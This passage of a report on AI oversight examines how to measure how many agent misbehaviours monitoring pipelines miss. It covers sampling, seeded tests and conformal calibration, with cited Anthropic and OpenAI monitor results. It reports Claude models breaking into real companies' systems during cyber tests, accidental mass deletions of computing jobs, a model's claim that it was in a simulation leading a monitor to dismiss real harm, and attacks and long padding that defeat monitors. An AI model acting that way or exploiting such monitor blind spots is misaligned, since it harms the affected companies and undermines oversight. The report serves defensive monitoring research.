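| Misses to rule out | Share of discards to read | Sessions | Hours |
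|---|---|---|---|
| 990 or more | 0.3% | 3,000 | 500 |
| 100 or more | 3% | 29,200 | 4,900 |
| 10 or more | 26% | 256,000 | 42,700 |
| 3 or more | 63% | 625,000 | 104,000 |
| 1 or more | 95% | 940,000 | 157,000 |

Ruling out three misses would occupy about 625 people for a month, and triage is meant to avoid that much reading. The table also assumes that readers recognize every red flag in the sample. If they recognize 80%, as in the example above, they have to read 79% of the discards instead of 63%. Their recognition rate may well be below 80%, because red flags are even rarer among the discards than in the ordinary reading pile, and people miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare.

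An elusion test of unread sessions also can't detect mistakes in the sessions that people did read. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that relying on the unreviewed documents alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. If readers miss 20% of the 18 red flags they receive, three or four flags end up among the sessions that people read and closed. There are only about 10,000 of those sessions, so a sample of them gives much tighter limits on the number of flags missed.

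Elusion tests are still worth running. A sample of 3,000 with no red flags is good evidence that the pipeline isn't losing thousands of them, as it might if a broken filter were discarding everything from one platform. ACEDS also advises against fixating on one sample size. An overseer can sensibly start by deciding how many misses would be intolerable, then use the table to find how many items the team would have to read. If the team can't read that many, it needs a different kind of test.

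### Dividing the discards into groups

In stratified sampling, the team divides the discards into groups, or strata, and samples more heavily from those where red flags are most likely. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, explains that this can improve estimates of recall if there is other evidence about how common relevant documents are in each group. Webber also warns that single-number estimates go most seriously wrong when a group is large and relevant documents are rare in it. Overseers face this situation, so a range is safer than a single number.

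Suppose agents handled passwords or customer data in 10,000 of the discarded sessions. If the team reads 3,000 of these and finds nothing, it can rule out nine or more misses among the 10,000, since 0.7 to the ninth power is about 4%. The same 500 hours spent sampling the whole pile would only show that it held fewer than 990 misses. But reading only sensitive sessions tells the team nothing about the other 980,000. If it splits its reading evenly between the two groups and still finds nothing, the limit is 18 misses for the sensitive sessions and nearly 2,000 for the others.

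Stratifying is therefore a good way to protect the sessions where a miss would do the most harm. It is much less useful for estimating how many red flags the pipeline misses overall, because most of the uncertainty comes from the largest, most routine group. Red flags that nobody foresaw are also likely to be in that group, since the team had no reason to put those sessions anywhere else.

Another approach estimates the number of misses without reading the discards. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animals again, and *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies this idea to deciding when to stop a document review. An overseer could run several different monitors on the same logs. If t monitors work independently, with f₁ red flags found by exactly one of them and f₂ by exactly two, a standard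 form of the estimate for those that every monitor missed is

((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Suppose three monitors find 15 red flags between them. Six were found by only one monitor, four by two and five by all three. The estimate is 2/3 × 36/8, or three more that all of them missed. If red flags vary in difficulty, the true number tends to be higher. Monitors built on similar models may also fail to recognize the same events, which then add nothing to the number found by one monitor or by two. The estimate is therefore useful mainly when it is high, which means the monitors are missing a lot. They may still be missing a lot when it is low.

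### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is a session with a known red flag that the team puts into the pipeline to see whether it gets through. This avoids the base-rate problem, because every test session contains something to find. If the true recall is r, the chance of catching all of n independent cases is r^n. At a recall of 95%, a pipeline would catch 59 out of 59 only 4.8% of the time, so a perfect score on 59 cases supports a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Supporting 99% takes 299 out of 299. A few misses raise the numbers:

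| Misses in the test | Cases needed for 95% recall | Cases needed for 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The team must choose the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the score looks good, the confidence level no longer holds.

These numbers are far smaller than the 625,000 sessions in the elusion test, but the result applies only to red flags like the seeded ones. Fifty-nine versions of one password theft, with different file names, are closer to a single test than to 59, because a monitor that recognizes one will probably recognize them all.

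Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview shows how much the share of harmful transcripts a monitor flags depends on the cases chosen to test it. The table gives this share for the same monitor in different tests. The monitor reads both the agent's inputs and its actions, and reasons before it answers.

| Test cases | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 100% |
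| SHADE-Arena, in which an agent with extended thinking pursues a secret side task | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 successful side tasks | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 cases run three times each | 87% |
| Real internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
| The best attack strategy devised by a METR tester | About 0% |

A company that tested only the synthetic transcripts could report perfect recall. The METR figure is a worst case, since the tester was looking for a way past the monitor, and Anthropic thinks its model would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses without being told about them. Neither number estimates recall for the red flags that occur in practice. The seven real transcripts probably come closest, but they are far too few for a reliable estimate, and other systems had often flagged them already.

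### Designing the cases

The test cases should vary in several ways, and each is best made by adding a red flag to a real, harmless session. Made-up sessions may look different from ordinary ones, so a model or reader could recognize them as tests.

A pipeline can handle serious and minor events differently. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. Anthropic's monitor flagged the exchanges, but the incidents never reached a researcher, probably because the next stage focused on the company's most dangerous scenarios. A test set of only sabotage attempts would not have revealed this loss, so the planted test cases should include accidents.

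Anthropic also put 200,000 tokens of harmless material before each of the MonitorBench Hard cases, and the share flagged fell from 87% to 63%. With another 200,000 tokens after each case, it fell to 32%. The 32% figure exaggerates the problem for Anthropic, which runs its monitor many times during a transcript, but anyone who runs a monitor only once at the end should take it seriously. On Anthropic's internal test set, lengthening the harmless opening from 200,000 to 400,000 tokens made no difference. A team should therefore test its monitor with the same event near the beginning, middle and end of both short and long sessions.

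Each seeded action should appear in several versions, because an agent may announce what it is doing, say nothing about it or give an innocent explanation. Anthropic later replayed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, to see whether its monitors would have caught them. New monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the harm as not real.

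Three levels of severity, two lengths, three positions and three wordings make 54 combinations. With 300 cases, each combination gets only five or six, and even catching six out of six supports a recall of only about 61%. The overall average may look precise while a dangerous combination is almost untested. It makes sense to choose one or two combinations that would be especially harmful to miss, such as a severe event with an innocent explanation halfway through a long session, and give each at least 59 cases.

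Each seed also needs a matching harmless session in which the same action was permitted. Otherwise a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging every deletion. Readers shouldn't know which sessions are seeded, and the team must keep a list of the seeds so that it can remove them from its incident statistics. US clinical laboratories already have to work this way, processing samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them alongside samples from real patients (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*).

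Seeding can still make readers look better than they are. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting many seeds also makes red flags more common in the queue, which may help readers find them. If the team plants 83 cases in one month and then stops, it has measured recall under easier conditions than normal. Planting the same number every month solves this, but at five a month it would take a year to collect 59, and the pipeline will probably change in that time.

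### Checking the grader

Someone has to decide whether each seeded event got through. Whether triage selected a session is a matter of record, but whether the summary mentioned the event takes judgment, and a team may be tempted to leave this to a model. The model judge in the study of coding agents' reports accepted 37 of 63 claims that a human coder had rejected. A grader that was equally lenient about missing events would count 59% of the misses as successes. A score of 59 out of 59 would then support a recall of only 88%, since

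(1 − r) × (1 − 0.59) ≤ 0.05, so r ≥ 0.88

Summaries are easy to check when each event is graded separately, because the team knows which line it planted. At one minute each, a person could check 300 summaries in five hours, so there is little reason to rely on a model for a test of this size. If the team does use a model, a person should check every case it marks as caught, because missed events wrongly marked as caught make the pipeline look better than it is. A person should also confirm that each seed contains a red flag, since an agent told to misbehave may fail or refuse, and the pipeline would then be right not to report one.

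For ordinary traffic, people can check a model's verdicts by sampling. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated behavior tests. They chose a substantial minority at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the model's scores. They report not seeing many important misses. But at ten minutes per transcript, 50 hours covers only 300, and even if all 300 were chosen at random and contained no misses, 1% of all transcripts could still contain one.

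### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), the AI governance research organization GovAI examined what companies disclose about monitoring their own agents after the fact. In this kind of monitoring, a model reads transcripts of completed actions and people review what it flags. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about it. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do.

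GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either company's monitoring works overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter may discard a transcript that a monitor has flagged. OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports means little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment
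2. report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review
3. report the share of those that the reviewers escalate
4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make sure that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones

Multiplying the first three together gives a reasonable estimate of end-to-end recall if the fifth holds. But all five concern deliberate attacks by a model, so a company could follow them all and still not know how often it misses accidents like the deleted computing jobs.

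Anthropic's Mythos Preview report includes a small test of the second recommendation. The company inserted five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic, and the later stage surfaced four of them. That is a respectable score for a stage that removes 95% of what the monitor flags and then uses hierarchical summaries to choose about 30 transcripts a week for a researcher. But four out of five is compatible with a recall as low as 34%. Anthropic did no similar test for its other monitor, which reads only the agent's output. The company also regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall, so the 80% recall from the test may no longer apply.

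Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research report, based on Anthropic's publications, that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50. That is about one in 2,000, so whether a red flag reaches a person depends almost entirely on the filters and summaries in between. Anthropic states in its August 2026 risk report that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. As of November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no public test of the human reviewers in either company's pipeline.

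One proposal closely matches the method described here, in which a company plants flaws across all of its agents' activity and reports the share that gets past both monitors and people. Apollo has already done the part that tests automated monitors. It seeded failures of varying severity into real agent sessions to test Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, two systems that check agents' actions.

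METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Such exercises seldom measure how often a monitor fails. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would check what the monitoring covers, what it flags and what happens to the flags. This seems the most practical way to get figures that outsiders can trust, because a seeded test needs access to the live pipeline, and a company that designs its own seeds can make them easy to catch.

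### Misses that came to light later

Anthropic got an unplanned measurement of recall from the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. The company first had agents search about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found that the search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, so the first search's recall was at most 75%.

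Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It was much stronger than the earlier search, mainly because its simple first stage covered far more transcripts. But finding four out of four incidents only supports a recall of at least about 47%, and even that figure is generous because the search's designers already knew what the four incidents looked like.

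The incidents also show why a measurement of recall needs a deadline. All four were eventually caught, but none would count as caught under a one-week limit. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, notes that the earliest of the three incidents first disclosed had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident dated from January and took about seven months to find.

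Pistillo and colleagues suggest dividing the delay into the time until a monitor flags the activity, the time until a person reviews it and the time until someone fixes the problem. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, so faster monitoring would hardly have helped. A sudden increase in flags would lengthen the wait for a reviewer. At 50 reviews a week, a backlog of 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear.

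### A results table

A team can put these measurements on one page. The figures below are invented for the running example. The team sent 200 seeded cases and 200 harmless twins through the pipeline, counted an escalation only if it came within a week, and had people grade every result. It also read 3,000 random discards. Forty of the seeds were quiet events halfway through long sessions, and they have their own row because the overall average hides how badly the pipeline handles them. The page should also give the date and the versions of the models, prompts and filters, since a change to any model, prompt or filter can make the results obsolete.

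| Measure | Count | Result | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covered the session | 190 of 200 | 95% | At least 91% |
| Summary included the event | 171 of 190 | 90% | At least 85% |
| Triage selected the session | 154 of 171 | 90% | At least 85% |
| Reader recognized the event | 123 of 154 | 80% | At least 73% |
| Reader escalated it within a week | 117 of 123 | 95% | At least 90% |
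| **End-to-end recall** | 117 of 200 | 58.5% | At least 52% |
| End-to-end recall for quiet events in long sessions | 12 of 40 | 30% | At least 18% |
| Harmless twins sent to readers | 2 of 200 | 1% | At most 3.2% |
| Red flags in a random sample of discards | 0 of 3,000 | None found | At most about 990 missed a month |
| Time from event to escalation | 117 cases | Median 9 hours, slowest tenth over 4 days | Not calculated |
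| Red flags of kinds that nobody foresaw | Not tested | Unknown | None |

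## Setting a statistical guarantee on omissions

A results table like that one shows how a pipeline performed after its builders chose the settings. In conformal calibration, the team instead starts by deciding what share of red flags it can accept losing, then uses labeled examples to find a setting that keeps the average loss below that level. The method works with any model that produces scores. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but people then have far more to read.

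### From labeled examples to a cut-off

Suppose a triage model gives every session a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the team has 99 past sessions that contain a red flag. The team scores all 99 and sets the cut-off at the lowest score, say 0.31. Readers then receive every session that scores 0.31 or more, so triage will miss the next red flag only if it scores lower than all 99 examples. If the new red flag is the same sort of case as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of coming last and a 99% chance of reaching a reader.

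This argument holds for any distribution of scores, provided the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If the company switches to a new agent that misbehaves in subtler ways, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the 99% figure no longer holds.

The 99% is also an average over all the sets of 99 examples the team might have collected. If the set they collected has no subtle cases, the cut-off will be too high. There is a 5% chance that the true miss rate is about 3% or more. To be 95% confident of 99% recall, the team would need 299 examples, the same number as for a seeded test with no misses.

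Strict guarantees can greatly increase the number of sessions people have to read. In the running example, if the scores of red flags and harmless sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, raising triage's recall from 90% to 99% raises its false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. Readers would receive about 100,000 sessions a month instead of 10,000, but would see fewer than two extra red flags.

### Keeping the important sentences

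Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, applied the idea to extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the source. The user of their method, Conformal Importance Summarization, chooses two numbers. The first, β, is the share of a document's important sentences that the summary must keep. The second, α, is the share of documents for which it may fail to do so. The method then has five steps:

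1. People mark the important sentences in n documents.
2. A model gives every sentence an importance score without seeing the marks.
3. For each document, software finds the highest cut-off that still keeps a share β of the marked sentences. If three marked sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the summary must keep them all, this cut-off is 0.4.
4. Software sorts the n cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position α(n + 1), rounded down. Call it q.
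5. The summary of a new document consists of every sentence that scores at least q.

The theorem behind the method requires the labeled documents and the new one to be exchangeable, and α to be at least 1/(n + 1). Then

1 − α ≤ P(summary keeps a share β of the important sentences) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

To see why, suppose someone also marked the new document, giving it its own cut-off, s. The summary keeps too few important sentences exactly when s is below q. By exchangeability, s is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps before, between and after the n known cut-offs. If q is the kth lowest known cut-off, k gaps lie below it, so the summary fails with probability k/(n + 1). Since k is α(n + 1) rounded down, this probability is at most α and falls short of it by less than 1/(n + 1).

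With 100 labeled documents and an error rate of 5%, the position is 0.05 × 101 = 5.05, which rounds down to 5. Suppose the five lowest cut-offs are 0.04, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18. Summaries then keep every sentence that scores at least 0.18, the fifth cut-off. At this setting, four of the 100 labeled documents would lose too many important sentences, and a new document would do so with probability 5/101, or just under 5%. As with triage, this probability is an average over possible sets of examples. For one particular set of 100, there is a 5% chance that the true error rate is about 9% or more.

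For an error rate of 1%, the position is 1, so one document with one badly scored sentence determines the cut-off for everything. With fewer than 99 documents, the position rounds down to 0, and the only way to guarantee that rate is to keep the whole text.

### How much text is left to read

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on earnings calls, customer-service conversations, news articles, scientific papers and medical conversations, with 100 labeled documents for each dataset. They repeated the calibration on 400 random splits of the data, and the average share of successful summaries stayed close to the theoretical limits. The theorem already implies this, so the amount of text the method removed is a more informative result.

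With an error rate of 20% and a requirement to keep 80% of the important sentences, the method removed 37% of the sentences in earnings calls using scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 10% of the sentences in those calls were important, so with perfect scores it could have removed around 90%. In the customer-service conversations, it removed 49%.

Of these datasets, the full scientific papers are the closest to an agent's log because they are the longest and have the smallest share of important sentences. Kuwahara and colleagues give that share as 0.14% in one place and 1.4% in another. The right figure must be 1.4%, or about three sentences per paper, because the papers averaged 216 sentences and 0.14% would be less than one. The method removed 47% of the text with Gemini's scores and 50% with the best of the simpler scoring methods. A reader would still have about 110 sentences to read,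 and for up to one paper in five the summary would omit too many of the important ones.

The scoring prompt would be a bad choice for oversight. It had the model score each sentence by how well it fitted the document's overall message, with low scores for sentences only remotely related to that message. A line about a copied password file in the middle of an ordinary repair would probably score low. If the labeled examples contained such lines, calibration would lower the cut-off to keep them, and the summary would then keep most of the log. Teams should therefore have the model score each line against their list of red flags.

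Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, found a way to remove more text under the same guarantee. They gave the model labeled examples of what counts as relevant instead of a long description. They chose the examples in four ways, such as by similarity to the new document or at random, and averaged the resulting scores.

Averaging the scores helps because the lowest-scoring important sentence limits how high the cut-off can be. Suppose one scorer gives two important sentences 0.2 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.3. A cut-off that keeps both sentences can be at most 0.2 with the first scorer and 0.3 with the second. The averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the cut-off can rise to 0.5. If both scorers had given the same sentence a low score, averaging would not have helped.

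In tests on seven tasks, the share of successful summaries stayed within one percentage point of the target. At an error rate of 20%, filtering by the averaged scores removed more text than using a detailed hand-written prompt on every task. The table gives the share of sentences removed on five of the tasks when the summary had to keep 80% of the relevant sentences.

| Task | Relevant sentences | Removed at 20% error | At 10% | At 5% |
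|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses in confidentiality agreements | 2.7% | 94.0% | 60.6% | 33.5% |
| Wikipedia passages that answer a question | 6.3% | 86.8% | 76.0% | 65.7% |
| Results in clinical trial reports | 2.0% | 80.3% | 61.1% | 16.8% |
| Wikipedia articles, summarized for a query | 2.5% | 76.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% |
| Earnings calls | 9.8% | 35.5% | 15.3% | 7.5% |

These are large improvements, but most of the savings shrink quickly as the guarantee gets stricter. At a 5% error rate, someone reading an earnings call would skip only one sentence in 13. On clinical trial reports at the same error rate, the hand-written prompt removed more (30.5%) than the averaged scores did, although adding a fuller description of the task put the averaged scores ahead again. The method also needs 150 to 440 labeled examples per task.

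### Flagging omissions beside a medical summary

Many readers would rather have a fluent summary than a set of extracted sentences. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the summary unchanged and also shows any source sentence that is important enough and seems to be missing from the summary. To find these sentences, a judge model, GPT-5-mini, scores each source sentence five times for importance and five times for whether the summary covers it.

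This requires two cut-offs, so there is no single ranking to take a quantile from. Bedi and colleagues listed 441 pairs of cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with the pair that surfaces everything. A document's loss is the share of its omissions that CARE fails to surface. They tested in turn whether the labeled documents ruled out an average loss above 15% for each pair, and stopped at the first pair that failed. Of the pairs that passed, CARE uses the one that gives readers the least to check. The team can then be 95% confident that the average loss is at most 15%. This is a stronger guarantee than Kuwahara's theorem, which doesn't limit how much worse the result can be with an unlucky set of examples.

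The team has to calibrate the two cut-offs together. When the researchers calibrated importance alone and then added an untested cut-off for coverage, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%. With joint calibration it stayed between 2% and 10% on all five datasets:

| Source text | Sentences per document | Omissions surfaced | Source sentences surfaced | Documents with an omission still hidden |
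|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 90.4% | 26.4% | 2.6% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 88.7% | 29.3% | 11.9% |
| Hospital records | 115 | 89.5% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 92.1% | 72.2% | 55.9% |
| Notes from a whole hospital stay | 359 | 90.9% | 65.7% | 93.6% |

CARE works well on short documents. On the conversations, a clinician checks about 15 sentences and sees nearly nine-tenths of what the summary left out. On hospital records, the clinician has to check 71 of 115 sentences for a similar result, and 71 sentences chosen at random would contain 62% of the omissions. In the longest documents, CARE nearly always misses at least one omission. Scoring those documents costs about $0.87 each. At that price, the million sessions in the running example would cost $870,000 a month, and many agent logs are much longer than these documents.

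Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, tried an earlier version of CARE in 75 reviews. With CARE, 79.0% of the omissions appeared either in the clinician's own highlights or in CARE's flags. Without it, clinicians highlighted 50.4%, and the reviews took just as long. But the 79.0% includes flags that the clinician ignored. With CARE, the clinicians' own highlights covered only 60.3% of the omissions, an increase that could be chance, and their edits fixed about as many omissions without the flags as with them, according to an automated check. The trial shows that CARE can point out omissions to readers, but it gives little evidence that readers act on them.

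The guarantee also depends on who labels the examples. Here GPT-5 labeled them, and by its labels CARE's average loss on 15 of the conversations was 3.3%. By the labels of two clinicians, it was 6.7% and 21.0%. The sample is small, but the difference is a good reason for a team to have its own reviewers label the examples. Otherwise the labeling model and the judge may both miss the same events.

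### Meeting the bound while losing every red flag

CARE gives a document with no omissions a loss of zero. This is reasonable for medical summaries, where omissions are common, but it makes the guarantee nearly useless for rare red flags. Suppose the team counts only omitted red flags, and one session in 50,000 contains one. A system that surfaced none of them would have an average loss of at most 0.002%, far below the 15% bound. Calibrating on 100 randomly chosen sessions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the sample would have only a 0.2% chance of including a red flag. Without one, the loss would be zero at every cut-off, so the procedure would select a cut-off that surfaces nothing.

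An overseer should mark only red flags as important and require the summary to keep all of them. If the overseer instead marks every important sentence and requires the summary to keep 80% of them, a summary of a session with ten such sentences may drop two, and the red flag could be one of those two every time.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured how badly an average guarantee can treat a rare class. They used conformal calibration to classify chemical compounds, for example as toxic or not toxic. For each compound the method returns one label or both, and it guarantees that the answer includes the true label 90% of the time. The overall rate met the target, but the rare class did much worse:

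| Property | Share in the rare class | Rare class covered, one shared cut-off | Rare class covered, its own cut-off | Labels per compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a particular enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23, then 1.23 |
| Enters the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05, then 1.26 |
| Triggers a stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12, then 1.49 |
| Failed a clinical trial for toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99, then 1.75 |

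The overall rate is an average weighted by class size, so a small surplus in a common class can offset a large shortfall in a rare one:

shortfall in rare class = (share of common class / share of rare class) × surplus in common class

For compounds that enter the brain, coverage of the common class was 7.9 percentage points above the overall rate. Multiplying this by 3.26, the ratio of the two classes' shares, gives a predicted shortfall of 25.8 points in the rare class, and the measured shortfall was 25.4. In the running example the ratio is about 50,000, so a method with an overall rate of 90% could cover 90.002% of harmless sessions and no red flags. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports a similar problem with images of skin lesions, where a method met its overall guarantee but fell short on the dangerous type, melanoma.

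### Calibrating on red flags alone

The standard remedy is to calibrate each class on its own examples. As the table shows, this brought the rare class back to about 90% or more. For the toxic compounds, though, the average answer grew from 0.99 to 1.75 labels out of a possible two, so at least three-quarters of the compounds received both labels. In triage, this would mean sending most sessions to a person because the model can't tell them apart. That would accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, but it may be more sessions than the readers can handle.

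For oversight, the remedy means calibrating only on sessions that contain a red flag, as in the triage example at the start. The guarantee then applies to red flags, however rare they are among all sessions. A team needs at least 99 red flags to guarantee an error rate of 1%. If it has only n red flags, it can accept a weaker guarantee of 1/(n + 1), which is 5% for 19 red flags.

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, took this approach with AI agents. They calibrated only on failed runs in which someone had labeled the decisive error, the earliest one that the agents could not recover from. Their method removes steps from the beginning and end of a run and keeps an unbroken stretch that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability. Readers therefore also see some surrounding steps. The method assumes that the run failed and contains one decisive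 error, so it can reduce the amount of reading once a run has been flagged, but it can't be used to decide which runs to flag.

It may be hard to find 99 real red flags. In the earlier example of losses at each step, people acted on about 12 a month, so collecting 99 would take more than eight months. Worse, these are the red flags that the pipeline already catches. If it tends to miss subtle ones, the examples will include too few of them and the cut-off will be too high. The team should include red flags found in other ways, such as user complaints, network alerts or random reading.

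A single guarantee for all red flags can hold even if a rare kind is often missed, but giving each of six kinds its own guarantee at 1% would take 594 examples. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes a compromise in which classes with similar scores share a cut-off. For instance, a team could pool stolen passwords with stolen encryption keys and keep deleted databases separate. The guarantee then applies to the pool as a whole, so the team should keep any especially dangerous kind out of it.

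### When the examples are invented

Most teams will have to make up part of the shortage of real red flags with seeded test cases, and nobody can prove that these resemble real red flags. If 80% of real red flags resemble the seeded ones and the team knows nothing about the rest, a guarantee of 99% recall on the seeded cases supports a guarantee of only about 79% recall on real ones.

The results for CARE are somewhat reassuring. Bedi and colleagues applied the cut-offs from each of the five datasets to the other four. The average loss stayed within the 15% bound in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The bound mostly held because the original losses were well below 15%, which left room for them to rise. A cut-off at the lowest of 99 scores has no such margin. A team that uses invented examples should set its cut-off somewhat lower than the calculation requires and accept the extra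 reading.

The team can also use real red flags to check whether its invented ones, the seeds, are realistic. If the two are exchangeable, the scores of real red flags should be spread evenly among those of the seeds. Suppose the team has 99 seeds and the next five real red flags all score below the 20th-lowest seed. If the seeds were realistic, the chance of this would be about one in 2,000, so the team should conclude that its seeds are too easy and recalibrate. An even spread is weaker evidence that the seeds are realistic, because real red flags that nobody found may have scored lower than the ones found.

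### Rewritten summaries and unforeseen events

Kuwahara's guarantee applies only to the extracted sentences. It no longer holds if a model rewrites them as smooth prose, because the model may drop or soften one. The researchers tested this on earnings calls by telling GPT-4o mini to shorten the extract without losing any information. The rewritten summaries met the requirement less often than the extracts did, but they still did much better than summaries the model wrote directly from the full text. Those kept the requested share of important information only 55–70% of the time, against a target of 80%. Extracting first is therefore worthwhile even for a team that intends to rewrite.

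The simplest way to preserve the guarantee is to show the extract next to the rewritten version, or at least to have software confirm that every line containing a red flag appears word for word in the rewritten version. Another way is to calibrate after the rewriting, as CARE does. Its labels record what is missing from the finished summary, so its guarantee covers the summary and the surfaced sentences together. Changing the summarizing model then requires a new calibration. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama 3.3 70B with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loss stayed below the bound, but the share of sentences surfaced in doctor–patient conversations rose from 29% to 46%.

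Either way, the guarantee covers only the summarization step. In the earlier example, raising the summaries' recall from 90% to 99% would raise end-to-end recall only from 58% to 64%.

A guarantee of this kind can't cover red flags that nobody foresaw, because there are no examples of them to calibrate on. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) proposes a partial answer for classes without labeled examples. Its method predicts a cut-off for the new class from how the cut-offs of other classes relate to properties of the trained classifier. This could help with a red flag that is on the list but has never occurred. However, the method guarantees only the overall average. It also can't help with an event that nobody thought to name, because the classifier must already include the class.

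A team can at least estimate how well its cut-off would catch a new kind of red flag. It can leave one kind, such as deleted backups, out of the calibration, count how many of those cases the resulting cut-off keeps, and repeat this for each kind. If the cut-off keeps 95% of familiar red flags but only 40% of the kind left out, the team should expect to depend heavily on random reading and on alerts from outside the pipeline. The true rate for new kinds may be even lower than 40%, because the test includes only kinds that someone thought of.
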